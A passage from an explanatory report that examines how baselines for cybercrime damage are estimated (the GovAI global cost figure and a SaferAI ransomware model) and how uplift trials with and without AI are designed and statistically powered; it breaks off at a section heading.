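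The factor of 3 is the weakest input. The survey measures the cost of each firm's most disruptive incident, not the combined cost of all its incidents, and the average affected firm had about 20 attacks in the year. If only the worst incident was costly, the factor should be 1 and the global figure falls to about $59 billion. If all 20 were equally costly, the figure rises to about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues expect the true figure to be nearer the low end, because a few bad incidents usually account for most of the damage, but they describe the 3 as a subjective judgment. Varying this factor from 1 to 20 moves the business estimate across a wider range than their 90% interval for the whole total.

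The sample also contains few of the firms where the largest losses occur. Fewer than 80 of the firms with cost data had 250 or more employees, a group that ranges up to companies with over 100,000. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million and the median was $170,000. With losses this uneven, a small sample will probably miss the worst cases and give too low an average. If it does include one, the average may be far too high.

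### How one answer becomes $10 billion

For individuals, the GovAI estimate relies on *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022), which surveyed 11,953 people in the United States about six crimes, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Multiplying the share of people who suffered each crime by the average loss gives an expected loss of $49 per adult per year.

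Lukosiute and colleagues adjust this for inflation since 2020 (× 1.25). They divide by 30%, because the six crimes made up about 30% of the cybercrimes against individuals that people reported to the FBI, then multiply by 267 million American adults and scale from the United States to the world (× 3.8). The result is about $207 billion. The report's table gives $240 billion, but the final estimate uses the rounded $200 billion.

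The 30% is another doubtful input. The calculation divides by 30%, but the same table lists the share as 14% for 2024 because investment and cryptocurrency fraud had grown so much. With 14%, individual losses would be about $444 billion and the overall total about $740 billion. The researchers say it might also be better to weight the crimes by money lost than by number of cases.

Surveys can include losses that victims never reported to the police, but a single answer can greatly change the estimate. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and nobody checks whether the claim is true.

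Errors in survey answers about losses don't cancel out, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. False reports also distort the estimate more when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reports could be false, and surveying more people would not reduce that proportion.

Florêncio and Herley found signs of survey noise in official figures. The US Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the cost of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. The agency excluded two implausible answers from the 2006 survey of almost 5,000 people, which would have added $37.3 billion to that year's estimate. An analyst looking for the effect of a new technology could read these swings as a sharp fall and then a sharp rise in crime, but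 they are more likely to be noise.

Herley co-wrote both the critique and Breen and colleagues' newer survey, which GovAI uses. That survey had a much larger sample than the one in the example, described each crime in plain language, and reported median losses as well as averages. Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the two, since an average far above the median means that a few respondents reported most of the total loss.

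The GovAI calculation still depends heavily on a few answers. Each respondent represents about 22,000 American adults. After the adjustments for inflation, other crimes and other countries, every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds roughly $354,000 to the global figure, so a single claim of $50,000 would add about $18 billion. Only around 130 people, 1.1% of the sample, lost money to bank and card fraud, but these losses account for $38 of the $49 expected loss, and therefore for more than three-quarters of the worldwide estimate for individuals.

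Surveys can also undercount losses because some victims don't admit to them. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that interviewed known fraud victims and found that only about half admitted to having been defrauded. There is no good evidence on whether this effect is larger than that of exaggerated claims. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the surveys they examined, mostly from the 2000s, deserved no trust at all. That seems too harsh for the newer survey if the aim is only to distinguish $20 billion from $200 billion or $2 trillion, but it is about right for detecting a 10% rise.

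### Security spending and the total

The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. Three market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues settled on $200 billion. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business estimate already covers. They didn't know how much, so they halved the $200 billion. The full market reports are expensive and the researchers worked from public summaries, so they could not check the firms' methods either.

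In the GovAI total, defence is only a quarter of the other costs. However, *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a 2013 study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that spending to prevent online fraud was about ten times the direct losses. The two studies cover different crimes and define the costs differently, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the $100 billion as well established.

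Adding defence spending to losses can also hide AI's effect. Suppose companies respond to AI by spending $50 billion more on security, and this prevents $50 billion in losses. The total stays the same even though fewer people become victims. An analyst should report losses and defence spending separately, and add them only if the decision depends on the full cost to society.

The three parts add up to the $500 billion total. Each source covers a different part, so the sources don't confirm one another, although GovAI's researchers describe them as independent. Part of the total can be roughly checked against the FBI data. The GovAI estimate includes about $275 billion in direct losses ($200 billion for individuals and $75 billion for businesses), which falls within the $70 billion to $631 billion range implied by the complaints, but that range is so wide that almost any plausible estimate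 would fall within it.

The researchers also estimated the earnings of scam compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to defraud people online. Multiplying the number of workers by the monthly quotas that some of them described gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year, but many workers probably miss their quotas. Ransoms and prices paid for workers suggest at most $35 billion. The researchers guess that the compounds earn between $35 billion and $111 billion a year. That is compatible with $200 billion in losses to individuals, since plenty of fraud happens outside the compounds, though nobody knows how much.

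The 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion is a judgment too. Lukosiute and colleagues show no calculation for it, and the outline of their report gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion. They could have entered a range for each input and run a Monte Carlo simulation, as FAIR analysts do, to show how much of the uncertainty comes from the factor of 3.

The estimate doesn't exactly match any of the comparison worlds in the previous section because its data come from different years. The survey of individuals dates from 2020, before attackers had useful chatbots. The British survey and the spending figures are from 2024 and 2025, when some attackers were already using AI. The estimate is a fair approximation of what cybercrime costs now, but not a clean measure of what it would cost without AI.

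### Can rich countries stand in for the rest?

Both surveys come from rich countries, and GovAI's method assumes that every other country loses the same share of its income. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output, so roughly three-quarters of the estimate for individuals is extrapolated. Britain produces about 3%, so about 97% of the estimate for businesses is extrapolated.

The main argument for scaling by income is that criminals target places with more money. Scaling by population would be worse, because it would assign the average Indian the same dollar loss as the average American. But Houtti and colleagues surveyed 8,369 people in 12 countries and found that the share of internet users who had lost money to scams in the past year was much higher in poorer countries (ρ = −0.73 with income per head). The share was 25% in South Africa and 7% in South Korea, where income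 per head was about 3.4 times as high.

The GovAI assumption holds between those two countries only if the average South African victim loses about a twelfth as much as the average South Korean victim. If the loss per victim were instead proportional to income, the average South African victim would lose a little under a third as much, and South Africans overall would lose about 3.6 times as large a share of their income as South Koreans. The survey counted victims but didn't measure their losses, so we can't tell from it which is closer. Still, it suggests that scaling by income understates what individuals lose in poorer countries.

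An industry estimate from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance put worldwide scam losses in 2023 at over $1 trillion, about 1% of global output. It put losses in Kenya, Vietnam, Thailand and Brazil at more than 3% of national output. Houtti and colleagues criticise the alliance's survey for not using representative samples, so its dollar figures deserve little weight.

For attacks on businesses, the estimate could be too high or too low. Companies in less digitised economies have fewer systems to attack but may also have weaker defences. Attack rates also depend on location. The security firm Kaspersky, which Lukosiute and colleagues cite, finds less ransomware than average in Russia and neighbouring countries, probably because many ransomware gangs are based there.

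If people outside the United States lose half as large a share of income as Americans do, the $200 billion estimate for individuals falls to about $126 billion. If they lose twice as large a share, it rises to about $347 billion. Scaling by income is therefore a defensible way to estimate the order of magnitude, but comparable surveys in a few large middle-income countries would improve the estimate more than another survey in Britain or the United States.

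### How large a rise reaches a threshold

Dividing a dollar threshold by the baseline gives the percentage rise in cybercrime needed to reach it:

| Extra damage a year | If the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

AI would therefore have to double the cost of cybercrime to add $100 billion if the low end of the interval is right, but a 10% rise would be enough if the high end is right. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 20% rise could come just from making existing attacks more efficient. They also doubt that anyone could detect a rise of that size in the loss data.

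The $100 billion figure comes from AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has referred to "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage since 2023. Read literally, that means at least $200 billion, which would require a 40% rise in cybercrime costs from the central estimate. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, referred to a similar level of damage, but the company had dropped the number by 2025. The $1 billion figure appears in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 and in SB 53, California's law on large AI developers. The GovAI report doesn't name a document that uses $10 billion.

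If AI raises both losses and defence spending by 20%, it adds $100 billion to the total cost. If it raises only the $400 billion in losses, they have to rise by 25% to add the same amount. Four successive AI releases that each raise the total by 5% would also add at least $100 billion.

The lower thresholds may be too broad. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* points out that if cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive causes more than $10 billion in damage a year. It asks whether governments should then ban useful improvements to ordinary software. A better search engine or a faster programming tool could plausibly make criminals 0.2% more productive, adding more than $2 billion in damage a year, so a threshold of $1 billion in total yearly damage would cover far more than dangerous AI.

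The people who set these thresholds mostly had single disasters in mind. OpenAI's $1 billion threshold, for example, applies to one incident, so a 0.2% rise spread over millions of small frauds would not qualify. Developers who want to cover that kind of harm need a separate threshold, higher than $1 billion, for the yearly total. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers may already require them to consider smaller attacks that add up, because its wording on large-scale cyberattacks does not limit the harm to a single event.

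A total also doesn't show which crimes AI would increase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Its values are illustrative, and it warns against using them in release decisions. Password theft through phishing gets $80 billion, from 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success. Ransomware against large companies gets $100 billion, from 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success. In the GovAI estimate, $100 billion of the $500 billion is security spending, so dividing the whole amount among attacks overstates the damage they do. Many other combinations of attempts, success rates and losses would also add up to $500 billion, and only evidence about each kind of attack can show which is right.

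## Building a baseline for one kind of attack

Analysts can also build a baseline from the bottom up, by estimating the four risk factors for one kind of attack. Murray and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of attack in their cyber report of December 2025. They published one of these baselines in full, with the reasoning behind each number, so readers can judge how well supported the estimates are.

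### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a route of attack. The researchers graded attackers on the RAND scale. For targets, they took American and British government lists of critical sectors and grouped the sectors that attract similar attackers. For routes, they started from a published list of attack types. Some entries, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so the researchers worked with cybersecurity experts to write out complete attacks instead.

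This gives far more combinations than anyone could model. The researchers favoured those that were common in historical data, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference. Nine remained:

| Attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|
| OC1: one amateur with up to $1,000 | Diverting a firm's invoice payments after a phishing email |
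| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then extorting the owner |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords and selling them to other criminals |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic until they stop working |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms |
| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity company |
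| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company serving several states |
| OC5: a top-priority unit of a leading state | Espionage against a large weapons maker |

Choosing scenarios where AI is expected to help makes sense if the aim is to find where AI matters. But the average uplift across the nine scenarios probably overstates the uplift for cybercrime as a whole, because the researchers left out attacks that AI barely affects.

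Selecting for past prevalence has the opposite problem, since it leaves out attacks that nobody attempts yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of beginners attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so no ratio can express what AI adds. An analyst would have to estimate from scratch how many beginners would attempt the attack with AI's help.

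The nine totals also don't add up to the full cost of cybercrime. The researchers often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it accurately, so the nine cover only part of cybercrime. Adding scenarios together also risks double counting. The damage from selling stolen passwords includes ransomware attacks that later use them, so a separate scenario for those attacks would count the same losses again.

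### Which steps have to succeed

The published baseline covers ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The attackers are crews of about ten people. Each crew is an "affiliate", meaning it uses ransomware from a larger criminal group, the operator, and gives the operator a share of the ransoms. The victims have 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and reasonable basic security.

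Attackers break into a firm through a known but unpatched flaw in an internet-connected system. They copy confidential data and encrypt the firm's files, then demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private. This combination is called double extortion.

For each of the 14 ATT&CK tactics, the researchers asked whether failing at it would ruin the attack. They left out persistence, which means keeping long-term access, because crews now often finish within a day. They also left out credential access, which overlaps with gaining administrator rights. Evading defences is essential, but they had already allowed for it in the chances of the other steps. They set two preparatory tactics, finding a vulnerable firm and obtaining the tools, at 100%, since a crew that fails at either never starts an attempt. That leaves nine steps that can fail:

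| Step | What the crew must do | Low | Most likely | High | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own commands or software there | 20% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% | 21% |
| Discovery | Find the important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% | 18% |
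| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| Collection | Gather confidential files | 75% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software | 80% | 90% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% | 8.0% |
| Impact | Encrypt files and disrupt the business | 60% | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |

The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the researchers' uncertainty. About one attempt in 16 succeeds if the most likely values are right, but the first three steps have very wide ranges. If the other six steps stay unchanged, the overall chance of success falls to 0.4% with those three at their low values and rises to 22% with them at their high values.

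The ranges are wide because the researchers had little evidence. For initial access, they found no figures on how often attempts to exploit a flaw succeed, so they estimated 60%, reasoning that crews choose flaws they can exploit reliably. They had slightly more evidence for the final step, including one company's figure that 58% of backups fail when firms try to restore them.

In some scenarios, the researchers also split a tactic into specific techniques, and the tactic's chance of success depends on how these combine. If two independent techniques each have a 50% chance of working, the tactic succeeds 25% of the time when the attack needs both, 75% when either is enough and the crew can try both, and 50% when the crew can try only one.

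### How many crews, and how many attempts

The estimate of ten crews comes from a long series of assumptions. The researchers put the number of operators at about 80, but they counted affiliates for only eight of them. Three large operators had 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones had 50 each, for a total of 700. The researchers assumed about 200 of these were ten-person crews. They then assumed that 40% of the crews target firms of this size (80), 40% of those use double extortion (32), and 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten.

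If the 72 operators the researchers left out had only five affiliates each, the total number of affiliates would rise from 700 to 1,060, and the number of crews would rise by half. The share of attacks that use double extortion is also uncertain. The researchers used a figure of about 41%, from a source that estimates how many attacks include a second form of extortion. Security companies report that 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involve data theft, but those figures include crews that steal data without encrypting anything. If the true share were 90%, there would be about 21 crews instead of ten. The researchers' own range is 1 to 40 crews, which alone moves the annual harm from about $10 million to about $410 million.

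An "attempt" begins when a crew tries to exploit a flaw in a firm it has selected, so searching the internet for vulnerable firms doesn't count. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each person working as an affiliate, but the researchers suspect that such figures count every phishing email or scan.

They estimated attempts per crew in three ways:

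- **Staff time** gives about 150 a year. An average attempt takes about five person-days, and six of the ten members work on attacks. That would allow six attempts a week, which the researchers halved because of the difficulty of coordinating the work.
- **Past successes** give about 350. Records suggest three or four successes per person per year, which implies about 35 attempts per person if 10% succeed.
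- **Income** gives about 400. This assumes that a crew needs one paid ransom a month to stay together, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that 30% of victims pay.

The researchers chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500, giving more weight to staff time. However, the two higher estimates assume a 10% success rate, while the probabilities for the nine steps multiply to 6.4%. Using 6.4% raises those estimates to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

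The researchers also interpret the records of past successes inconsistently. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers treat an affiliate as one person in this calculation but as a whole crew when they count crews. In the model, each crew has about 13 successes a year. That is far too many if each LockBit affiliate was a crew of ten, and far too few if each was one person, because a crew of ten would then have about 30.

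Better records of successful attacks would help, but an analyst also needs data on failed attacks to estimate efficacy uplift, even if the total number of victims is known exactly. The 128 successes a year in the model could come from 2,000 attempts with a 6.4% success rate or from 12,800 attempts with a 1% success rate. The annual harm is the same in both cases, but perfect AI help could raise the success rate at most 16-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

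### What a successful attack costs

The ransom is one of two parts of the damage. In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, the typical payment by firms of this size was $106,000. The researchers treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median demand in the previous year's survey, to estimate a mean payment of $550,000. Only about 30% of victims pay, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack.

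Recovery costs include lost business, staff time and new equipment. The Sophos survey puts them at $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees, which the researchers rounded to $650,000. The total is $815,000, or about $0.8 million. The baseline is then:

10 crews × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The baseline depends heavily on the survey year. In the previous year's Sophos survey, firms of this size reported a mean ransom demand of $1.7 million and paid 93% of what was demanded, which implies a mean payment of about $1.6 million. Their recovery costs were $1.5 million. Sophos also reports that at least 56% of victims pay, compared with about 30% in figures from Coveware and Chainalysis, two companies that track ransom payments. With all the higher figures, a successful attack costs about $2.4 million, and the baseline triples to roughly $300 million.

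Estimates also differ between companies. CrowdStrike puts the average ransom payment in 2024 at $2.73 million, while Coveware puts it at about $550,000 for early 2025. Some of the difference comes from what the companies ask. Sophos, for instance, asks firms about their most significant attack, so its averages are probably too high for ordinary attacks. The British survey behind GovAI's global estimate has the same weakness.

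Multiplying the most likely values can also understate expected harm, which depends on averages. A factor's average is higher than its most likely value when its range extends much further above that value than below it. Murray and colleagues point out that the $102 million comes from simple multiplication, not a simulation. For their simulations, they use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If we treat the 5th and 95th percentiles as the lowest and highest values, this gives an average of 13.5 crews instead of ten. Doing the same for every factor gives about $160 million a year. An analyst who compared the $102 million with a simulated result that includes AI would mistake part of the difference between them for uplift.

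### Checking the result

Murray and colleagues ran two sanity checks, one of which was whether the crews would earn a believable income. Each crew collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms (200 × 0.064 × $165,000), or $210,000 per member. After the operator takes about 20% and the crew pays its other costs, each member keeps roughly $150,000. That is well above the roughly $30,000 the researchers assume a cybersecurity professional earns in Russia, but well below the income of one convicted LockBit affiliate, who extorted $1.9 million in about three years. The researchers consider the figure plausible.

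The other check compares the estimate with global ransom payments, which Chainalysis put at $813 million in 2024. The ten crews have 100 members and collect about $20 million between them. The researchers assume about 3,000 people work as affiliates worldwide. If they all collected as much per person as the ten crews, the total would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the Chainalysis figure.

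These checks are useful, but they leave out the most uncertain parts of the model. Neither tests the scenario's assumption of ten crews, because the income per member and the implied global total would be the same with 40. The checks also cover only ransoms, while recovery accounts for 80% of the estimated damage.

Victim counts provide a check on the model's number of crews. Ransomware groups were claiming about 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025, or roughly 8,400 a year. To compare this total with the baseline, we can apply the model's shares for firm size, double extortion and route of entry, and assume that ten-person crews carry out two-thirds of attacks because they contain about two-thirds of the people. That leaves about 260 victims, compared with 128 in the model. Criminals may exaggerate their claims and may not list victims who pay quickly, so agreement to about a factor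 of two is about as good as one could expect. It suggests that the baseline has the right order of magnitude.

### Partial success, anchoring and the world without AI

The model counts an attack as a success only if every step works. In its figures, crews copy data from 160 firms a year but encrypt files at only 128 of them. The other 32 firms have lost confidential data, but the model counts their losses as zero. If each of them suffered half the damage of a complete attack, the total would rise by about 12%. The error could grow, because some groups have moved towards stealing data without encrypting anything. Murray and colleagues give Cl0p as an example.

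Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can also give too low an estimate when some firms are weak in several ways at once. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half of all firms are weak, and each step works against them 90% of the time. The other half are strong, and each step works against them 10% of the time. Each step then works 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% success rate for the whole attack. The true rate is 41%, because most of the firms where the first step works are weak ones, against which the second step usually works too.

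The researchers avoid this mistake in principle by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. But it is hard to know whether people actually answer that question, especially when the available statistics describe all firms and not just those that attackers have already entered.

One expert reviewed each baseline, and the researchers usually accepted any changes the expert suggested. They acknowledge that seeing a finished model may have anchored the reviewers, pulling their estimates towards its numbers. The reviewer caught all three errors that the researchers planted as a test, which is somewhat reassuring. But a reviewer who notices an implausible 5% may still accept 60% for a step where they would have said 35% if asked before seeing the model. The researchers suggest having several experts build models separately, then work towards agreement, which would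 be better but more expensive.

The researchers define the world without useful AI as one where AI cannot solve even the easiest of the test tasks they later use to estimate uplift. As evidence that attackers were recently close to that situation, they note that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test in 2024. But GPT-4o did solve some of the exercises, and even a model that fails at them may help attackers write scripts or search through stolen documents.

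Several of the most important inputs are also more recent than that. The ransom and recovery costs come from 2025, and the counts of operators from 2024 and 2025. Using older data would reduce any effect of AI on the baseline but introduce other errors. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and its affiliates' average ransom fell from about $53,000 in 2020–2023 to about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. The average recovery cost Sophos reported across firms of all sizes rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. The choice of "pre-AI" year could therefore nearly double or halve the baseline recovery cost for reasons unrelated to AI.

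### How far anyone has validated cyber risk models

Established cyber risk models would be a firmer basis for comparison if their predictions had a good record, but there is limited evidence that they do. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed research on quantifying cyber risk and organised it with a causal model that separates harm from the factors behind it. They found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional, which is encouraging for analysts who want to borrow methods from other kinds of risk. But they found that researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, a basic fact that a baseline should supply.

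Woods and Böhme also warn that simple statistical relationships can be spurious. A bank, for example, may attract more attackers than a bakery, spend more on security and still suffer more break-ins. Comparing the two would suggest that security spending causes break-ins. The ransomware baseline could have a similar error wherever it uses an average across firms to estimate how well a defence works. Woods and Böhme consider causal models most useful for evaluating security measures, and argue that studying harm alone leads to fatalism.

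Later work has not filled the gap. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) surveyed several lines of modelling and concluded that they lacked strong empirical support because data was scarce. It also describes a disagreement about whether cyber losses behave like other operational losses, such as those from fraud or equipment failure. One analysis of 30,000 cases found them very similar, while the economist Martin Eling's group concluded that they differ. In *Quantifying Risk*, Bobrow (2021) proposed that the US government hold an open competition to demonstrate that quantitative models can improve security, which suggests that the benefit was not yet well established.

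Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that these models can give an "overly rosy view of risk", depending on the data behind them. RiskLens, which sells such models, replied in *Cyber Risk Quantification Too "Rosy"?* (2023) that it had created FAIR, which it described as the standard model of this type. If FAIR is the standard, that is a reason to use its terms, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates are accurate.

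Kovrr's *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) is more candid, although Kovrr also sells models. It explains that a modelled loss describes a range of possible years, but a company experiences only one at a time. A company could stay below its expected loss for ten years and then exceed its one-in-a-hundred-year loss twice in eighteen months.

The ten quiet years would be very weak evidence about the model, since most of the expected loss comes from rare bad years. Two extreme losses so close together would be stronger evidence. If the model were right and the years were independent, the chance of such a loss in both of two given years would be 1 in 10,000. A single company with two such losses could reasonably start to doubt its model, but among tens of thousands of companies, a few would have them even if every model were correct.

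Validation therefore requires data from many companies. If 1,000 firms used an accurate model, about ten should exceed their one-in-a-hundred-year loss in an average year, though one flaw in widely used software could hit many of them at once. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* that firms have long considered the necessary data on defences, incidents and losses too sensitive to share. The paper proposes using encryption methods that calculate totals for a group of firms without revealing any one firm's data.

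Pooling would help most with the cost of an attack and the effect of particular defences, because firms can observe both. It would help less with the success rate, since firms don't notice every failed attempt, and it would not show how many crews there are. Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper that they rely on experts' estimates of AI's effect on the attackers themselves because data on actual harm are still too scarce to validate their models.

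## Testing people with and without AI

Experts who estimate how much AI helps attackers can get the most direct evidence from human uplift studies, which are controlled trials that compare people doing the same task with and without access to AI. These trials let researchers observe the difference instead of inferring it from loss records or from how well an AI system performs alone.

Biology has had more of these trials than cybersecurity. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies or were running one in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, with a median of 110 participants.

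### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people of known skill, assign them at random to work with or without AI, and give both groups the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, patience and everything else, so AI is the only systematic difference between them.

A hacking contest shows the problem with letting people choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reported on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. About 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. But a team that can connect an AI agent to its hacking tools is probably more skilled than average and might have done better even without the agent. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 27-point gap AI caused.

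The control group normally keeps ordinary tools such as a search engine, but researchers have to work to keep it from using AI. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the researchers supplied laptops to all 153 participants and blocked AI models for the control group on the laptops and the network. Everyone also had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, so a lack of practice was less likely to hide an effect.

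If a fifth of a control group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, a true gain of 18 percentage points will appear to be about 14. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit cheating without penalty and their data could be excluded.

Researchers usually measure whether people complete the attack, how many steps they reach and how long they take. A higher completion rate corresponds most closely to efficacy uplift in the formula for expected harm. A trial cannot measure volume uplift, because the researchers decide how many people take part and what they attempt. If AI's main effect is to lead more people to try hacking, the trial will miss it.

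*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study of this kind, in which Meta tested 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds outside security. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. With AI, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

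Everyone worked without AI first, so when they got the model they could apply what they had just learned, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Wan and colleagues also mention biases that would make it look less useful, such as AI sessions that ran into people's meetings. A crossover design deals with the practice effect by having half the participants start with AI and half without. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes such a design for testing whether AI helps software developers fix security flaws. Its researchers calculated that they needed 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. A crossover needs fewer people than a trial with separate groups because it compares each person with themselves.

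### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a larger randomized trial. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

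The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity, but the trial did not aim to cover expert hackers.

AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

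Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gains for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. They describe the evidence for this as limited, and the numbers support that description.

### What a trial of 157 people can detect

By convention, a difference between the groups is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result when AI has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%.

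To see roughly what RAND could detect, suppose the 157 participants formed four groups of about 40 (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI) and everyone attempted the easiest chain. Suppose also that 30% of the novices completed it without AI and 48% with it, which gives the 18-point gain. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance between repeated trials, is then:

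√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −3 to +39 points. This range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a 39-point rise, from 30% to 69%, which would more than double the expected harm if the other risk factors stayed the same.

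For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If p is the completion rate without AI and q the rate with it, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39 |
| 30% | 48% | 111 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 |
| 1% | 3% | 764 |

With 40 novices per group, a trial has a good chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, but only about a 39% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points. Combining novices and technical participants into two groups of 78 lowers the smallest gain the trial can reliably detect to about 21 points. These figures assume that 30% of participants finish without AI. If only 10% of novices did, groups of 40 could reliably detect a gain of about 25 points instead of 30.

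Small trials can also exaggerate how much AI helps. In the example with groups of 40, a difference has to exceed about 21 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 18 points, every significant result in AI's favour overstates it.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. The two gains differ by 13 points, but if they have similar standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

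The distinction between "not significant" and "no uplift" matters most when a developer uses a trial to justify a release. The developer should decide in advance how large a gain would be unacceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules it out. If the limit were 10 percentage points, a trial with 40 people per group could not rule out a gain that large even if both groups had the same completion rate, because the interval would still extend to about +20. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends stating what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to detect, which makes sense for cyber studies too.

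### When almost nobody finishes

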